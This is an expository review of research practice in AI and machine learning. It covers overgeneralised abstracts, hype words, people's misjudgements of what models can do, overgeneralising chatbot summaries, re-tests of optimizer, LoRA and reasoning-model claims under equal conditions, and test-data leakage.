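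Wentworth assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems. He says that arguing for this properly would take hundreds of pages, and links to other posts instead. Without that assumption, his argument explains why Bob keeps working on debate but gives no reason for him to stop. Someone who finds debate promising will see Bob's persistence as good judgement. Alignment researchers also disagree about which problems are hard and important, so someone who doesn't flinch from the hard problems as they see them could also spend years on the wrong one.

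Researchers can also learn from early progress, or the lack of it, how hard a problem is likely to be. Suppose Alice thinks her problem is equally likely to be like the easy one in the model or like the hard one. After a year without results, the chance that it is the easy kind falls from 50% to 18%. After a year with results, it would have risen to 89%. Leaving after a year without results can therefore be sensible, although neither outcome shows how much the problem matters. When researchers don't know where an answer lies, it is also reasonable to start where searching is easiest.

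Many researchers considered deep neural networks impractical until 2012, when one called AlexNet made a breakthrough in image recognition. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed 5,359 scientists who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet. For each year, it scored how closely a scientist's new papers resembled their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. From 2013, a score ten points higher was associated with about 0.3 more papers a year at those conferences, but also with a citation rank about two percentile points lower. Before 2013, similarity had almost no association with citations.

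AlexNet's visible success was thus a useful signal of where the field was going, and researchers who changed direction got more citations per paper. Citations partly measure fashion, since researchers who move to a new topic also cite other papers about it. Bao and colleagues report that their results hold up when they account for the popularity of topics, but no citation count can show that the popular work was more valuable. Their results also show that funders would have favoured the scientists who moved if they judged by citations, but those who stuck with their old topics if they counted papers.

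The drift towards easy problems can also help solve hard ones. Suppose that in the model, results on the easy problem produced tools that raised the yearly success rate on the hard one from 10% to 40%. In the long run, 50 people would work on the hard problem and get 20 results a year, whereas the original 100 people, without the tools, got only 10.

Two of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* made a related case for studying current language models, however likely human-level AI is to come from something else. Researchers can examine today's models to learn how things might go wrong, which they can't do with a system nobody has invented. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has likewise argued for work with short feedback loops. But researchers still have to show that their tools carry over to the harder problem. Assuming the tools will, because early results look good, is the first-step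 fallacy, and Wentworth lists the hope of "useful marginal progress" among Carol's rationalisations.

### What data would settle it

The most useful record would cover everyone who started on each problem, including those who left, with the reasons they gave at the time. If later researchers with longer funding solved problems that people like Alice had abandoned, that would suggest the field had been driving people away too early. If well-funded attempts kept failing at the same obstacle, her lack of progress would look more like a reliable warning. Arb Research's review could provide part of this record, since it comes out every year and also tracks work that didn't succeed.

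Funders could run an experiment to measure how much short grants push people towards easy problems. They could randomly assign one-year or five-year grants to applicants whom reviewers had rated about equally, then compare the problems the two groups chose and what each had achieved ten years later. This would avoid the main weakness of the comparison by Azoulay and colleagues. It wouldn't show which problems matter most, so people who didn't know which grants had paid for the work would still have to judge its value.

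Researchers could test the stepping-stone argument by tracing which earlier results a solution to a hard problem used. It would support Bob if progress on eliciting latent knowledge relied on tools from debate or interpretability, and Wentworth if work on the easy problems was mostly useful for further work on them.

Wentworth also makes a prediction that others could check sooner. He thinks that people with roughly the technical skills of a postdoctoral physicist tend to see ways to approach the hard problems, while most recruits see none. A funder could test this by giving the same problems to physicists and to the field's usual recruits, agreeing in advance on what would count as progress, and publishing every outcome, including the failures.

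## How results are worded by authors and understood by readers

Researchers usually have to describe their results in very little space. The average computer science abstract has about 156 words (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025, *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*), and some readers read only the abstract. Authors who need to save words can easily drop the name of the model they tested, as in the composite case of GPT-4o mini and clinical diagnosis. The conclusion then covers every language model, including future ones.

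### From one model to AI in general

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate, mainly from automatic labels, that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about AI as a category. They gave each title and abstract to a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which labelled the conclusion as about either the tested model or language models as a class. They also labelled a sample themselves and, after settling their disagreements, had 231 papers to check the automatic labels against.

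The language model missed about a quarter of the abstracts that people had labelled as general, and wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest. The share it labelled as general, about 42%, was therefore too low. Correcting for these errors gives 52.5%, with a range of 47.3% to 57.9%. The estimate also depends on the human judge, and is 50.2% using only one author's labels and 58.6% using only the other's.

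General conclusions are also becoming more common. Their odds rose by a factor of 1.23 with each year of publication, which is about five percentage points a year when the share is near half. The trend doesn't seem to come from the automatic labelling, because human labellers also found more of them, in 42.4% of the papers published in 2022–2024 and 59.9% of those published in 2025–2026. Gringras and Salahshoor don't know why authors write this way. Some may believe that one model represents the rest, some may be following the usual template for an abstract, and some may be vague on purpose to attract attention.

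Some general conclusions are justified. Authors who tested the ten best models from several companies can reasonably write about "current language models", but authors who tested one small model can't. The 52.5% includes both. Gringras and Salahshoor also counted papers with three faults at once: a model well behind the best available, missing or weak test settings, and a general conclusion without any comparison with people. In medicine, law, education and science, where they expected such a comparison, 8.9% of papers had all three. The share rose to 36.8% when they counted either a general conclusion or a missing comparison as the third fault. The share of seriously misleading abstracts depends heavily on the definition, but it is probably well below half.

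Leaving out the model's name makes positive findings sound more general than they are, just as it does negative ones. A school buying software, for example, may hear that AI shows promise in tutoring without learning which model was tested. Gringras and Salahshoor had expected papers with negative conclusions to use weaker models, relative to the best available at the time, than papers with positive conclusions. They found no clear difference (0.29 points on the capability index in the opposite direction, with a range that included zero). Positive conclusions therefore seem to be based on outdated models about as much as negative ones are.

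Even the full paper often omits details of how the model was tested. Among papers with available full text that tested a model capable of step-by-step reasoning, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on. Only 18.4% of all the full texts gave the test date. Gringras and Salahshoor think authors could supply the most important details in about two sentences: the exact model version, the level of AI capability the conclusion is meant to cover, and whether reasoning was on.

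### Counting promotional words

Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted "sensational" words in the abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. These are words that promote a paper's importance, novelty, rigour, scale or similar qualities. The rate rose by about half, from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, which amounts to less than one extra word in a 150-word abstract. It rose more slowly in preprints from other fields.

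Cunningham and colleagues counted occurrences of 139 hype terms in 17 million abstracts from 23 fields, published between 2000 and 2024. The terms became more common in every field. Business had the highest rate for most of the period, but computer science now ranks first.

The rise in hype terms sped up from 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. To see whether AI writing tools were involved, Cunningham and colleagues also counted words that language models overuse, such as "delve" and "showcases", in abstracts from computer science, mathematics, medicine and physics. The quarter of abstracts with the most of these words had about 30% more hype terms than the quarter with the fewest. This doesn't prove that the tools cause hype, since authors who like grand language may also be keener to use them. Some words may also have been counted as both AI text and hype. "Groundbreaking", for example,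 is a standard hype term and one of the ten words most typical of AI text in their data. Hype terms were also spreading long before the tools existed.

Word lists also count many uses that are not hype. The 139 terms include "significant", "robust" and "first". "Significant" has a technical meaning in statistics, and a machine-learning researcher may call a method "robust" because it still works on blurred images. For *Hype or not?*, Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025) had three researchers read 550 sentences from summaries of medical research grants. Each sentence contained one of 11 adjectives about novelty. The readers judged "innovative" to be hype in 82% of its uses, but "novel" in only 36% and "first" in 34%.

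The three readers judged "groundbreaking" to be hype every time, but this was almost inevitable because their rules treated the word as an exaggeration in nearly any context. Even with these rules, they at first disagreed about 119 of the 550 sentences. They resolved most of these by discussion and dropped 13. The percentages may differ in machine learning, but they show that a raw count of such words isn't a direct measure of hype. The upward trend can still be real if the share of uses that aren't hype hasn't risen too.

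A bigger limitation is that an author can overgeneralise without using promotional words. Neither "Language models fail at clinical diagnosis" nor "Our method solves reasoning in language models" contains any. "A novel and robust method for scheduling trains" contains two, but can be an accurate description. Finding overgeneralisation requires comparing the claim with the evidence.

### Checking claims against a paper's own evidence

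James and colleagues automated this comparison in RIGOURATE. They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. Eight language models searched the rest of each paper for passages, tables and figures that supported each claim, then scored the claim from 0 (fully supported by the evidence) to 1 (clearly overstated). The models scored each claim first using the paper alone and then again with each peer reviewer's comments. The comments raised the scores by only 0.028 on average, though they raised low scores and lowered high ones.

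James and colleagues tested how wording affects the scores by rewording a claim from one paper about how language models represent sentences, while keeping the evidence the same. A version saying that observations "suggest" a certain movement is one of several processes at work scored 0.1, while "we formally prove" that the movement always ends at one point scored 0.85, because the paper reported experiments but no such proof. "Formally prove" isn't promotional in tone, so a search for hype adjectives would not find it. In the full collection, claims with higher scores tended to use more words of certainty and completeness, such as "will", "fully" and "exactly".

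The automatic scores need more human checking. Two people rated 30 claims, and their agreement with the scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. James and colleagues also used only papers that had received the same overall score from every reviewer, which leaves out the papers reviewers disagreed about most. They wanted to train a program that detects overstatement, so the scores shouldn't be read as an estimate of how common overstatement is.

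Rangarajan and Krishnan had six language models rate the readability of NeurIPS abstracts. The ratings stayed roughly level from 1987 to 2022 and then improved. But scores from standard readability formulas, which use features such as word and sentence length, showed the abstracts getting harder to read, with a faster decline after 2022. Perhaps the formulas are too crude, or perhaps language models give higher ratings to the style that language models produce. Either way, this is another reason why a study that uses language models to judge wording should also show that people agree with them.

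### Names that assume the answer

Researchers can also put a claim into a name. In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND". Someone who does this assumes what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested that researchers use a meaningless label instead and see whether they could still persuade anyone that the program understood something.

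A current example is the "thinking" or "reasoning" setting that AI companies offer with their models. When a user switches it on, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which often makes the answer better. The name is convenient and may well be accurate, but nobody can tell from it how well the model will handle a new kind of problem. A plainer name, such as "intermediate steps", would describe the setting without implying how well it works, which researchers can easily test by comparing answers with the setting on and off.

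### What people conclude from one answer

Authors may widen a claim, but readers also do so on their own when they see what a system can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles, and the survey produced 18,972 examples.

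When the two questions were paired at random, people usually didn't change their minds, so they don't assume that a model that can answer one question can answer anything. Vafa and colleagues therefore steered the survey towards pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, and trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, it identified the first about 81% of the time. A simpler method, based only on whether the model people were judging had answered correctly, managed 60%. People's generalisations therefore follow patterns that depend on what the questions are about.

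A more capable model can be less useful if its user expects too much of it. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, and its user trusts it only with arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Its user sees that it can do advanced calculus and trusts it with all three. If the user gives it equal numbers of each kind of problem, it gets 67% right, while the weaker model, which is given only arithmetic, gets 100% right.

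Real models had similar gaps. When people saw Meta's Llama 2 model correctly track the positions of football players after a swap, they became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question, but it got that one wrong. It also correctly answered a question about David Hume's moral philosophy, but failed to pick out which of two short stories, one of which had somebody stabbing a man in the heart, described something clearly immoral.

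Vafa and colleagues then compared eight language models using a score that rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. GPT-4 came first, with 0.569 out of 1, for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong. It came last for a very cautious user who wants to be 99% sure, but its score of 0.379 was only slightly below the best model's 0.392. The researchers also took the users' beliefs in this comparison from the trained predictor and did not watch real people hand over work, so the ranking is much weaker evidence than the survey.

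*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) cites an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave highly trained consultants access to GPT-4 for real work. They found that the consultants became less productive when they misjudged whether GPT-4 could do a task.

### Why the usual rule fails for machines

A person who can solve a hard mathematics problem can usually solve an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people expect the same of AI. They took 414 problems from an international school test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) solved 82% of the problems, while the average person solved 67%. But ChatGPT's successes were unrelated to how hard people found the problems.

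Dreyfuss and Raux then paid people for accurate predictions. They asked 222 participants to predict the answers of a randomly chosen person and 911 to predict those of ChatGPT. When the share of people who failed a problem was ten points higher, participants lowered their forecasts by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants therefore assumed that problems harder for people are also harder for ChatGPT, about half as strongly as they did for a person, when they should not have assumed this at all. They also raised their forecasts more after a success on a hard problem, and lowered them more after a failure on an easy one.

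An invented example shows why this rule works for people but is misleading when applied to machines. A teacher meets a new student, who is equally likely to be strong or weak. The table gives the chances that a strong student, a weak student and a machine will solve each kind of problem. Both kinds are equally difficult for the machine.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Strong student | 95% | 60% |
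| Weak student | 70% | 10% |
| Machine | 66% | 66% |

At first, the teacher should expect the student to solve 82.5% of easy problems and 35% of hard ones. If the student solves a hard problem, the probability that they are strong rises from 50% to 86%, and the teacher should expect them to solve 91% of easy problems. If the student instead fails an easy problem, the probability that they are strong drops to 14%, and the teacher should expect them to solve only 17% of hard ones.

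After one impressive success, someone who reasons about the machine in the same way will expect it to solve 91% of easy problems, which is 25 points too high. After one silly mistake, they will expect it to solve 17% of hard problems, which is 49 points too low. The same reasoning can therefore produce either hype or dismissal, depending on what people see first.

Seeing many results doesn't always correct the habit. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux chose problems so that ChatGPT solved 66% of both the easy and the hard ones, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. Participants chose between a person and the AI 60 times, and learned each time whether their pick had succeeded. They then chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 right answers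 out of 20. Giving everything to the AI would yield 13.2, and giving everything to people 10.1.

The AI's presentation made a difference. Of the 59 participants who saw an AI with a name, which typed out its answers and which the instructions described in human terms, 34% gave it all the problems and 55% chose the best plan. Of the 58 who saw a neutral "black box", 15% gave it all the problems and 73% chose the best plan. This supports McDermott's worry about names, although the experiment changed the name, the display and the description together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Dreyfuss and Raux also picked the problems to make overuse of the AI as likely as possible, so the 34% isn't an estimate of how often people overuse AI in ordinary life.

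Other experiments have had similar results. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes earlier research in which people were good at predicting another person's performance on one task from their performance on a different one, but poor at doing the same for a language model.

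All these experiments used models much weaker than today's. The human rule does little harm on school mathematics if a model solves almost every problem. It can still mislead people where a model's abilities are uneven, and the experiments don't show how common that is among the models of 2026. The participants also saw an AI's answers or results rather than reading research papers. Readers of an abstract have even less information, since it may not mention which tasks the model failed.

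### When a chatbot writes the summary

Qualifications to a finding can also be lost when people ask a chatbot to summarise research, as many now do. An author may write that a drug lowered blood pressure in 40 men over 60, but someone reading the summary may learn only that the drug lowers blood pressure.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when instructed to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases.

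The newer models in the test tended to do worse than the older ones, so general progress in AI had not fixed the problem by early 2025. Peters and Chin-Yee couldn't test the models of late 2026, which may behave differently. They recommend testing models specifically for this fault and lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words.

### Failures that outlive the models

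Readers can also keep treating a failure as current long after better systems have appeared. Bowman complained that researchers do this too when they cite an old program's mistakes as facts about current ones. Failures may be so memorable partly because people are more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer than after a right one, as they were in Vafa and colleagues' data. Their trained predictor put the average chance at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

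How strange a mistake looks also matters. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real errors made by Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that answers most questions well but sometimes misunderstands them. For example, it might answer a question about which brand of car seat to buy with advice on where to install one, or with a recommendation for baby food. Parents had rated the two errors in each such pair as equally useless, but a person could more easily have made the mistake about installing the seat.

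About half of the participants saw only the understandable errors, and the rest saw only the strange ones. Confidence in the chatbot fell in both groups, but the drop was 80% larger among those who saw strange errors. When Dreyfuss and Raux offered everyone a link to either the chatbot or some parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen strange errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% went on to use it, compared with 3.3%. These were about six and 15 people, so the difference in use is much less certain than the change in confidence. The participants had some reason to react this way, since a person who made such strange mistakes would probably be a poor adviser, but the chatbot's strange errors didn't indicate that its other answers were bad.

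Dreyfuss and Raux also used a theoretical model to study what happens as AI improves if people judge it by how hard tasks are for humans. In the model, these people start using AI too late, then use it for too much, including tasks that people still do better. Someone who dismisses AI today because of a silly mistake could therefore become overconfident in it later, without changing how they reason.

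Published research can make old failures look current. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, GPT-3.5 or an older model was the strongest model tested in 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025 (9%) and 185 of 3,868 papers from early 2026 (5%). These figures are uncertain because most of the papers named only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume meant GPT-3.5. If that assumption is right, some of the failures that look current in the literature come from a model from 2022 or 2023.

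In a strong setup, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that the score would fall to about 10% if a researcher used older models, switched off reasoning, took away tools and took other shortcuts. The estimate is only illustrative, because they had direct measurements for just three of the nine steps, and each of those also involved a change of model version. But it shows how a researcher could honestly report a score of 10% while a much better system was already available.

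Current models may still fail in the way an older paper reported. Gringras and Salahshoor have built an online tool that shows how far the model in a given paper lagged behind the best one available at the time, but only a new test can show whether a better model would pass.

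## Published advances tested again under equal conditions

Careful reading can show that an abstract claims too much, but only another experiment can show whether a method works as well as its inventors reported. In a fair re-test, researchers use the same data for the old and new methods and put the same effort into choosing settings for each. They also repeat each experiment with several random seeds (different random starting points). They don't use the final test data to make any of these choices.

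Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues applied these rules in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) to two optimizers, the procedures that adjust a neural network's internal numbers (its parameters) during training. AdamW has been the usual choice for language models for years, and Muon is a newer alternative. They trained two small language models, and a small image classifier on two versions of a photo collection. For each task, they tried 23 combinations of settings per optimizer, then used the best ones to train five pairs of models from matching seeds. They scored the finished models on the test data once, after fixing the rules for the analysis.

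With equal amounts of training data, Muon had a lower loss (a measure of prediction error) in all 20 pairs. But Muon needs more calculation at each step, and its updates took more than half of the training time, compared with less than a tenth for AdamW. With equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on both language models. These models had at most 34 million parameters and the researchers used a basic version of Muon's code, so AdamW's lead may not hold for large models. Researchers who retest a method therefore need to state whether they equalised data, training time or another resource.

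The amount of tuning also mattered. With one randomly chosen combination of settings, Muon did 13.7% worse on average than with its best settings, and AdamW did 7.5% worse. With ten combinations to choose from, both came within 1% of their best. Someone who tried very few settings could easily have underrated Muon.

### How one setting can create an advance

A comparison can be unfair even when both methods get identical settings. LoRA adapts a language model to a new task by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Researchers have published many variants, usually with evidence that they beat the original. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) compared them at eight learning rates, which control how far the parameters move at each training step.

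At the lowest learning rate, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.06 on a set of school mathematics problems, while plain LoRA scored 52.82. A paper that reported only this comparison could claim an 11-point advance. But LoRA-GA starts with gradients (the values the optimizer uses to update the parameters) about 100 times as large, so it can learn well at a rate much too low for plain LoRA. When the researchers raised the rate, plain LoRA improved, and its best score was higher than that of most variants.

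LoRA-GA may still be useful to someone who can't try many learning rates, but a test at a single rate can't show whether it is the better method in general or only helps when the rate isn't tuned. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-tested ten LoRA methods and also found that plain LoRA often matched or beat its successors once each had a suitable learning rate. Some variants kept a small lead in particular situations, but that lead often disappeared in other situations.

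The problem is older than language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Schmidt and colleagues re-tested optimizers in 2021, they found that the best choice depended on the task and that unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed speed-ups. In 2023, Kaddour and colleagues found that a properly tuned AdamW was still competitive for training older types of language model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists other areas where simple, well-tuned baselines beat months of newer work, such as continual learning, in which a model must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

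### Machine learning for fluid equations

Partial differential equations describe how air, water and other fluids move. Computers can solve them only approximately, and standard methods let the user trade accuracy for speed, for example by dividing the space into fewer cells. Many researchers have tried to solve these equations faster with machine learning.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 papers that compared the speed of a machine-learning method with that of a standard one on fluid-related equations. In 76 of them, the machine-learning method was faster. They then checked whether these 76 papers compared the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the standard method was an efficient one for that equation. Sixty papers (79%) failed at least one of these checks, two were doubtful,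 and 14 seemed fair. Those 14 tended to report smaller improvements.

McGreivy and Hakim also re-ran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The most cited paper had reported a method up to 1,000 times faster than a standard solver on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. When they switched to another standard method on a grid of 7 by 7 cells, the advantage fell to seven times. The method in the second most cited paper went from 24 times faster than its baseline to ten times slower. In nine of the ten cases, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the original one. Machine learning was slower than the stronger baseline in seven cases and faster by a reduced margin in the other three.

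In addition to the problem of weak baselines, papers on one slower approach rarely mentioned its speed. McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, another machine-learning approach, which researchers know to be slower than standard methods at this job. Only 12% mentioned speed relative to standard methods anywhere, and 8% did so in the abstract. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard methods on speed, 80% said so in the abstract. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the review included those 76 only if they compared speeds. Still, 12% is very low for a field in which speed is the main reason to use machine learning.

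The 79% depends on two specialists' judgement of what counts as an efficient method, although they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure. The seven losses out of ten are harder to generalise, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly re-ran highly cited papers on fairly simple problems. The other 66 papers might have done better or worse.

### Faster training for language models

Training a large language model is very expensive, so an optimizer that halved the cost would be valuable. Inventors of new optimizers have often claimed this saving, typically by reporting that their method reaches the same loss as AdamW twice as fast.

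Many of these inventors had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a model from 2020. Wen, Hall and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, and AdamW trained a model with 100 million parameters up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore seem to double the speed of training without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW.

Wen, Hall and colleagues then compared ten optimizers with AdamW on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer one setting at a time until no further change helped, except at the largest size, where they predicted good settings from the smaller models. Seven of the ten were still faster than AdamW, but none was more than 1.4 times as fast. Two of the others, Lion and Adam-mini, are mainly meant to save memory and were about as fast as AdamW. The advantage shrank as models grew, and at 1.2 billion parameters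 Muon and another optimizer, SOAP, were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. They extrapolated this trend and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion.

Three months later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, challenged the idea that the gain shrinks as models grow. The best settings change with a model's size, and retuning them for every large model takes too much computation. Qiu and colleagues worked out rules for adjusting the settings as models get wider. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they left the settings unchanged, the advantage quickly disappeared.

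A re-test can therefore hide a real advance if it uses poor settings for the new method. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the computing power needed, so small errors matter a lot. Re-testers also disagree about which optimizer is best. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov and colleagues (2025) found that two other optimizers performed better than Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues think this is largely because Semenov and colleagues processed much less text at each training step.

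Later results have been more favourable to Muon. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) changed how Muon controls the size of the parameters in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, which raised its speed-up at 1.2 billion parameters from about 10% to between 20% and 30%. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, by Khona, Vavre and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026), tested Muon on models with up to 72 billion parameters. On a 30-billion-parameter model, with equal amounts of text per step, Muon tied with AdamW on coding (62.2 points each) and beat it by about three points on mathematics.

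On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon was 4.5 points ahead on coding but three points behind on mathematics. That comparison was less equal, because Muon processed twice as much text per step. Khona and colleagues also matched the learning rates with a formula instead of tuning each optimizer separately, so neither optimizer necessarily had its best settings. Even so, the prediction that Muon would fall behind at seven billion parameters now looks too pessimistic. Companies have adopted Muon for some of their largest models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The re-tests didn't support the claim that Muon doubles training speed, but it does seem to be a real improvement.

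### Reasoning gains from reinforcement learning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Many groups then tried to improve small models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the behaviour that leads to correct answers. They often measured progress on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points to the score.

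Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and found that scores on small tests varied greatly between runs of the same model. Even moving a model to different hardware changed its AIME'24 score by up to eight points. They then re-tested published models with suitable settings, averaging ten runs on the smallest tests and three on the others.

Ten of these models were versions of R1-Distill, a family of small models already trained to reason by imitating R1. Only one of the ten, DeepScaleR, clearly improved across the tests. Its score rose from 28.7 to 37.0 on AIME'24 and from 22.3 to 30.3 on AIME'25. Another group had reported gains of 10–15% for its Open-RS models, but the re-test found no significant improvement. Two more models gained modestly, mostly on AIME'24, but did not improve significantly on AIME'25, which suggests that their training had fitted the older test too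 closely. Two of the nine models other than DeepScaleR were meant to give shorter answers, so it would be unfair to call all nine failures.

Reinforcement learning worked better on base models, which have had no training in following instructions. One base model for mathematics scored 64.3 on a set of 500 problems, and Oat-Zero, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, scored 79.4. But the base model's developer had also released an instruction-trained version, which scored 82.9. Oat-Zero was therefore about 15 points better than the base model and 3.5 points worse than the instruction-trained version. Both comparisons are legitimate, since researchers can use the first to judge whether reinforcement learning taught the model anything, and people who want a good model can use the second to decide whether to choose Oat-Zero.

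Training on written-out reasoning from stronger models held up well when retested. OpenThinker, trained this way, scored 88.3 on the 500 problems, up from 77.1 for the model it started from, and also improved greatly on the 2025 competition. Results from the small models of early 2025 are weak evidence about reinforcement learning at the largest companies, which have far more data and computing power.

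### When test data leak into training

A stronger baseline won't help if the model has already had access to the answers. Researchers call this leakage, and it can be hard to notice. A hospital might train a model on one scan of a patient and test it on another scan of the same patient, so the model can succeed by recognising the person. A model that predicts who has high blood pressure might be given data on who takes pills for it. Researchers might also test a model on past events after training it on later ones.

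Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan keep a list of reviews that have found leakage in scientific work that uses machine learning. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The version of the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, includes 41 reviews, which found 648 affected papers in 30 fields. The earliest of these reviews, from 2001, examined 15 papers on family relations and found that none had separate test data.

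Kapoor and Narayanan also corrected four papers on predicting civil wars, all of which had reported that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After they removed the leaks, the complex models did not do substantially better in any of the four.

Most entries on the list are weaker evidence than this, because they show that there was a leak but not that the result disappears without it. Kapoor and Narayanan say that such a failure doesn't make a claim wrong, and that the claim may still hold in narrower circumstances. The share of affected papers varies a lot between reviews, from 18 of 122 in one on brain imaging to 156 of 171 in one on law. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that the total is a vast underestimate. They think medical fields dominate the list because medical researchers check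 each other's work more carefully, so a field's absence from the list is not a sign of good practice.

### How many advances survived

The table gives results for the methods that researchers reran. An advantage here means any clear gain over the baseline, even one much smaller than the original claim.

| Field | Number re-tested | Share that kept an advantage | Main cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
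| Machine learning for fluid equations | 10 methods | 3 of 10, all with smaller gains | Slow baselines, or baselines more accurate than necessary |
| Optimizers for language models | 10 optimizers | 7 of 10, none more than 1.4 times as fast | Poorly tuned AdamW |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 10 methods | No exact share, but plain LoRA often matched or won | Unsuitable learning rates |
| Reinforcement learning on R1-Distill | 10 models | 1 of 10, though two aimed at shorter answers | Variation between runs, and fitting to older tests |
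| Reinforcement learning on base models | 7 models | 7 of 7 against the base model, but only 1 clearly beat the maker's own tuned version | Choice of a weaker baseline |
| Civil war prediction | 4 papers | 0 of 4 | Leaked test data |

These shares are not base rates for AI research, because people usually re-test a field when they already suspect something is wrong with it. Poor tuning in many LoRA studies prompted *Learning Rate Matters*, and growing numbers of inconsistent claims led Hochlehnert and colleagues to re-test reasoning models. Researchers have less reason to check a field where comparisons are careful, and a re-test that confirms the original results may attract less attention. The true share of advances that survive could therefore be much higher than the table suggests. It could also be lower in fields that nobody has checked, or where the original researchers published too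 little about their work for others to repeat it. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026), which compares methods for making predictions from linked tables of data, found a public tuning procedure for only one of the existing deep-learning baselines.

Adding up the rows would not help either, because several of the seven successful optimizers are closely related and three of the R1-Distill models came from a single project. The standard for success also differs between rows. An optimizer that is 10% faster counts as a success, while a reasoning model with a five-point gain can count as a failure because its scores vary so much.

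The shares also don't measure how fast a field is moving, because researchers can drop the methods that fail and keep the ones that work. Suppose ten groups each claim to have doubled training speed. Nine of the methods don't help, and the tenth makes training 1.4 times as fast. All ten claims were too high, but everyone can now use the tenth method. If the same thing happens three years in a row and the gains multiply, training becomes about 2.7 times as fast, even though none of the 30 claims was accurate.

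## How often new ideas fail when every attempt is counted

The re-tests covered only methods already published as successes. Measuring how often new ideas fail requires a list of attempts compiled before anyone knew the results. AI researchers rarely keep such lists, so some of the best evidence comes from psychology and from software companies.

### Psychology papers accepted before the results

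For a registered report, a journal reviews the research question and methods and decides whether to publish before the results are known, so the researchers don't lose the publication if their hypothesis fails. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports and in a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results were positive in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

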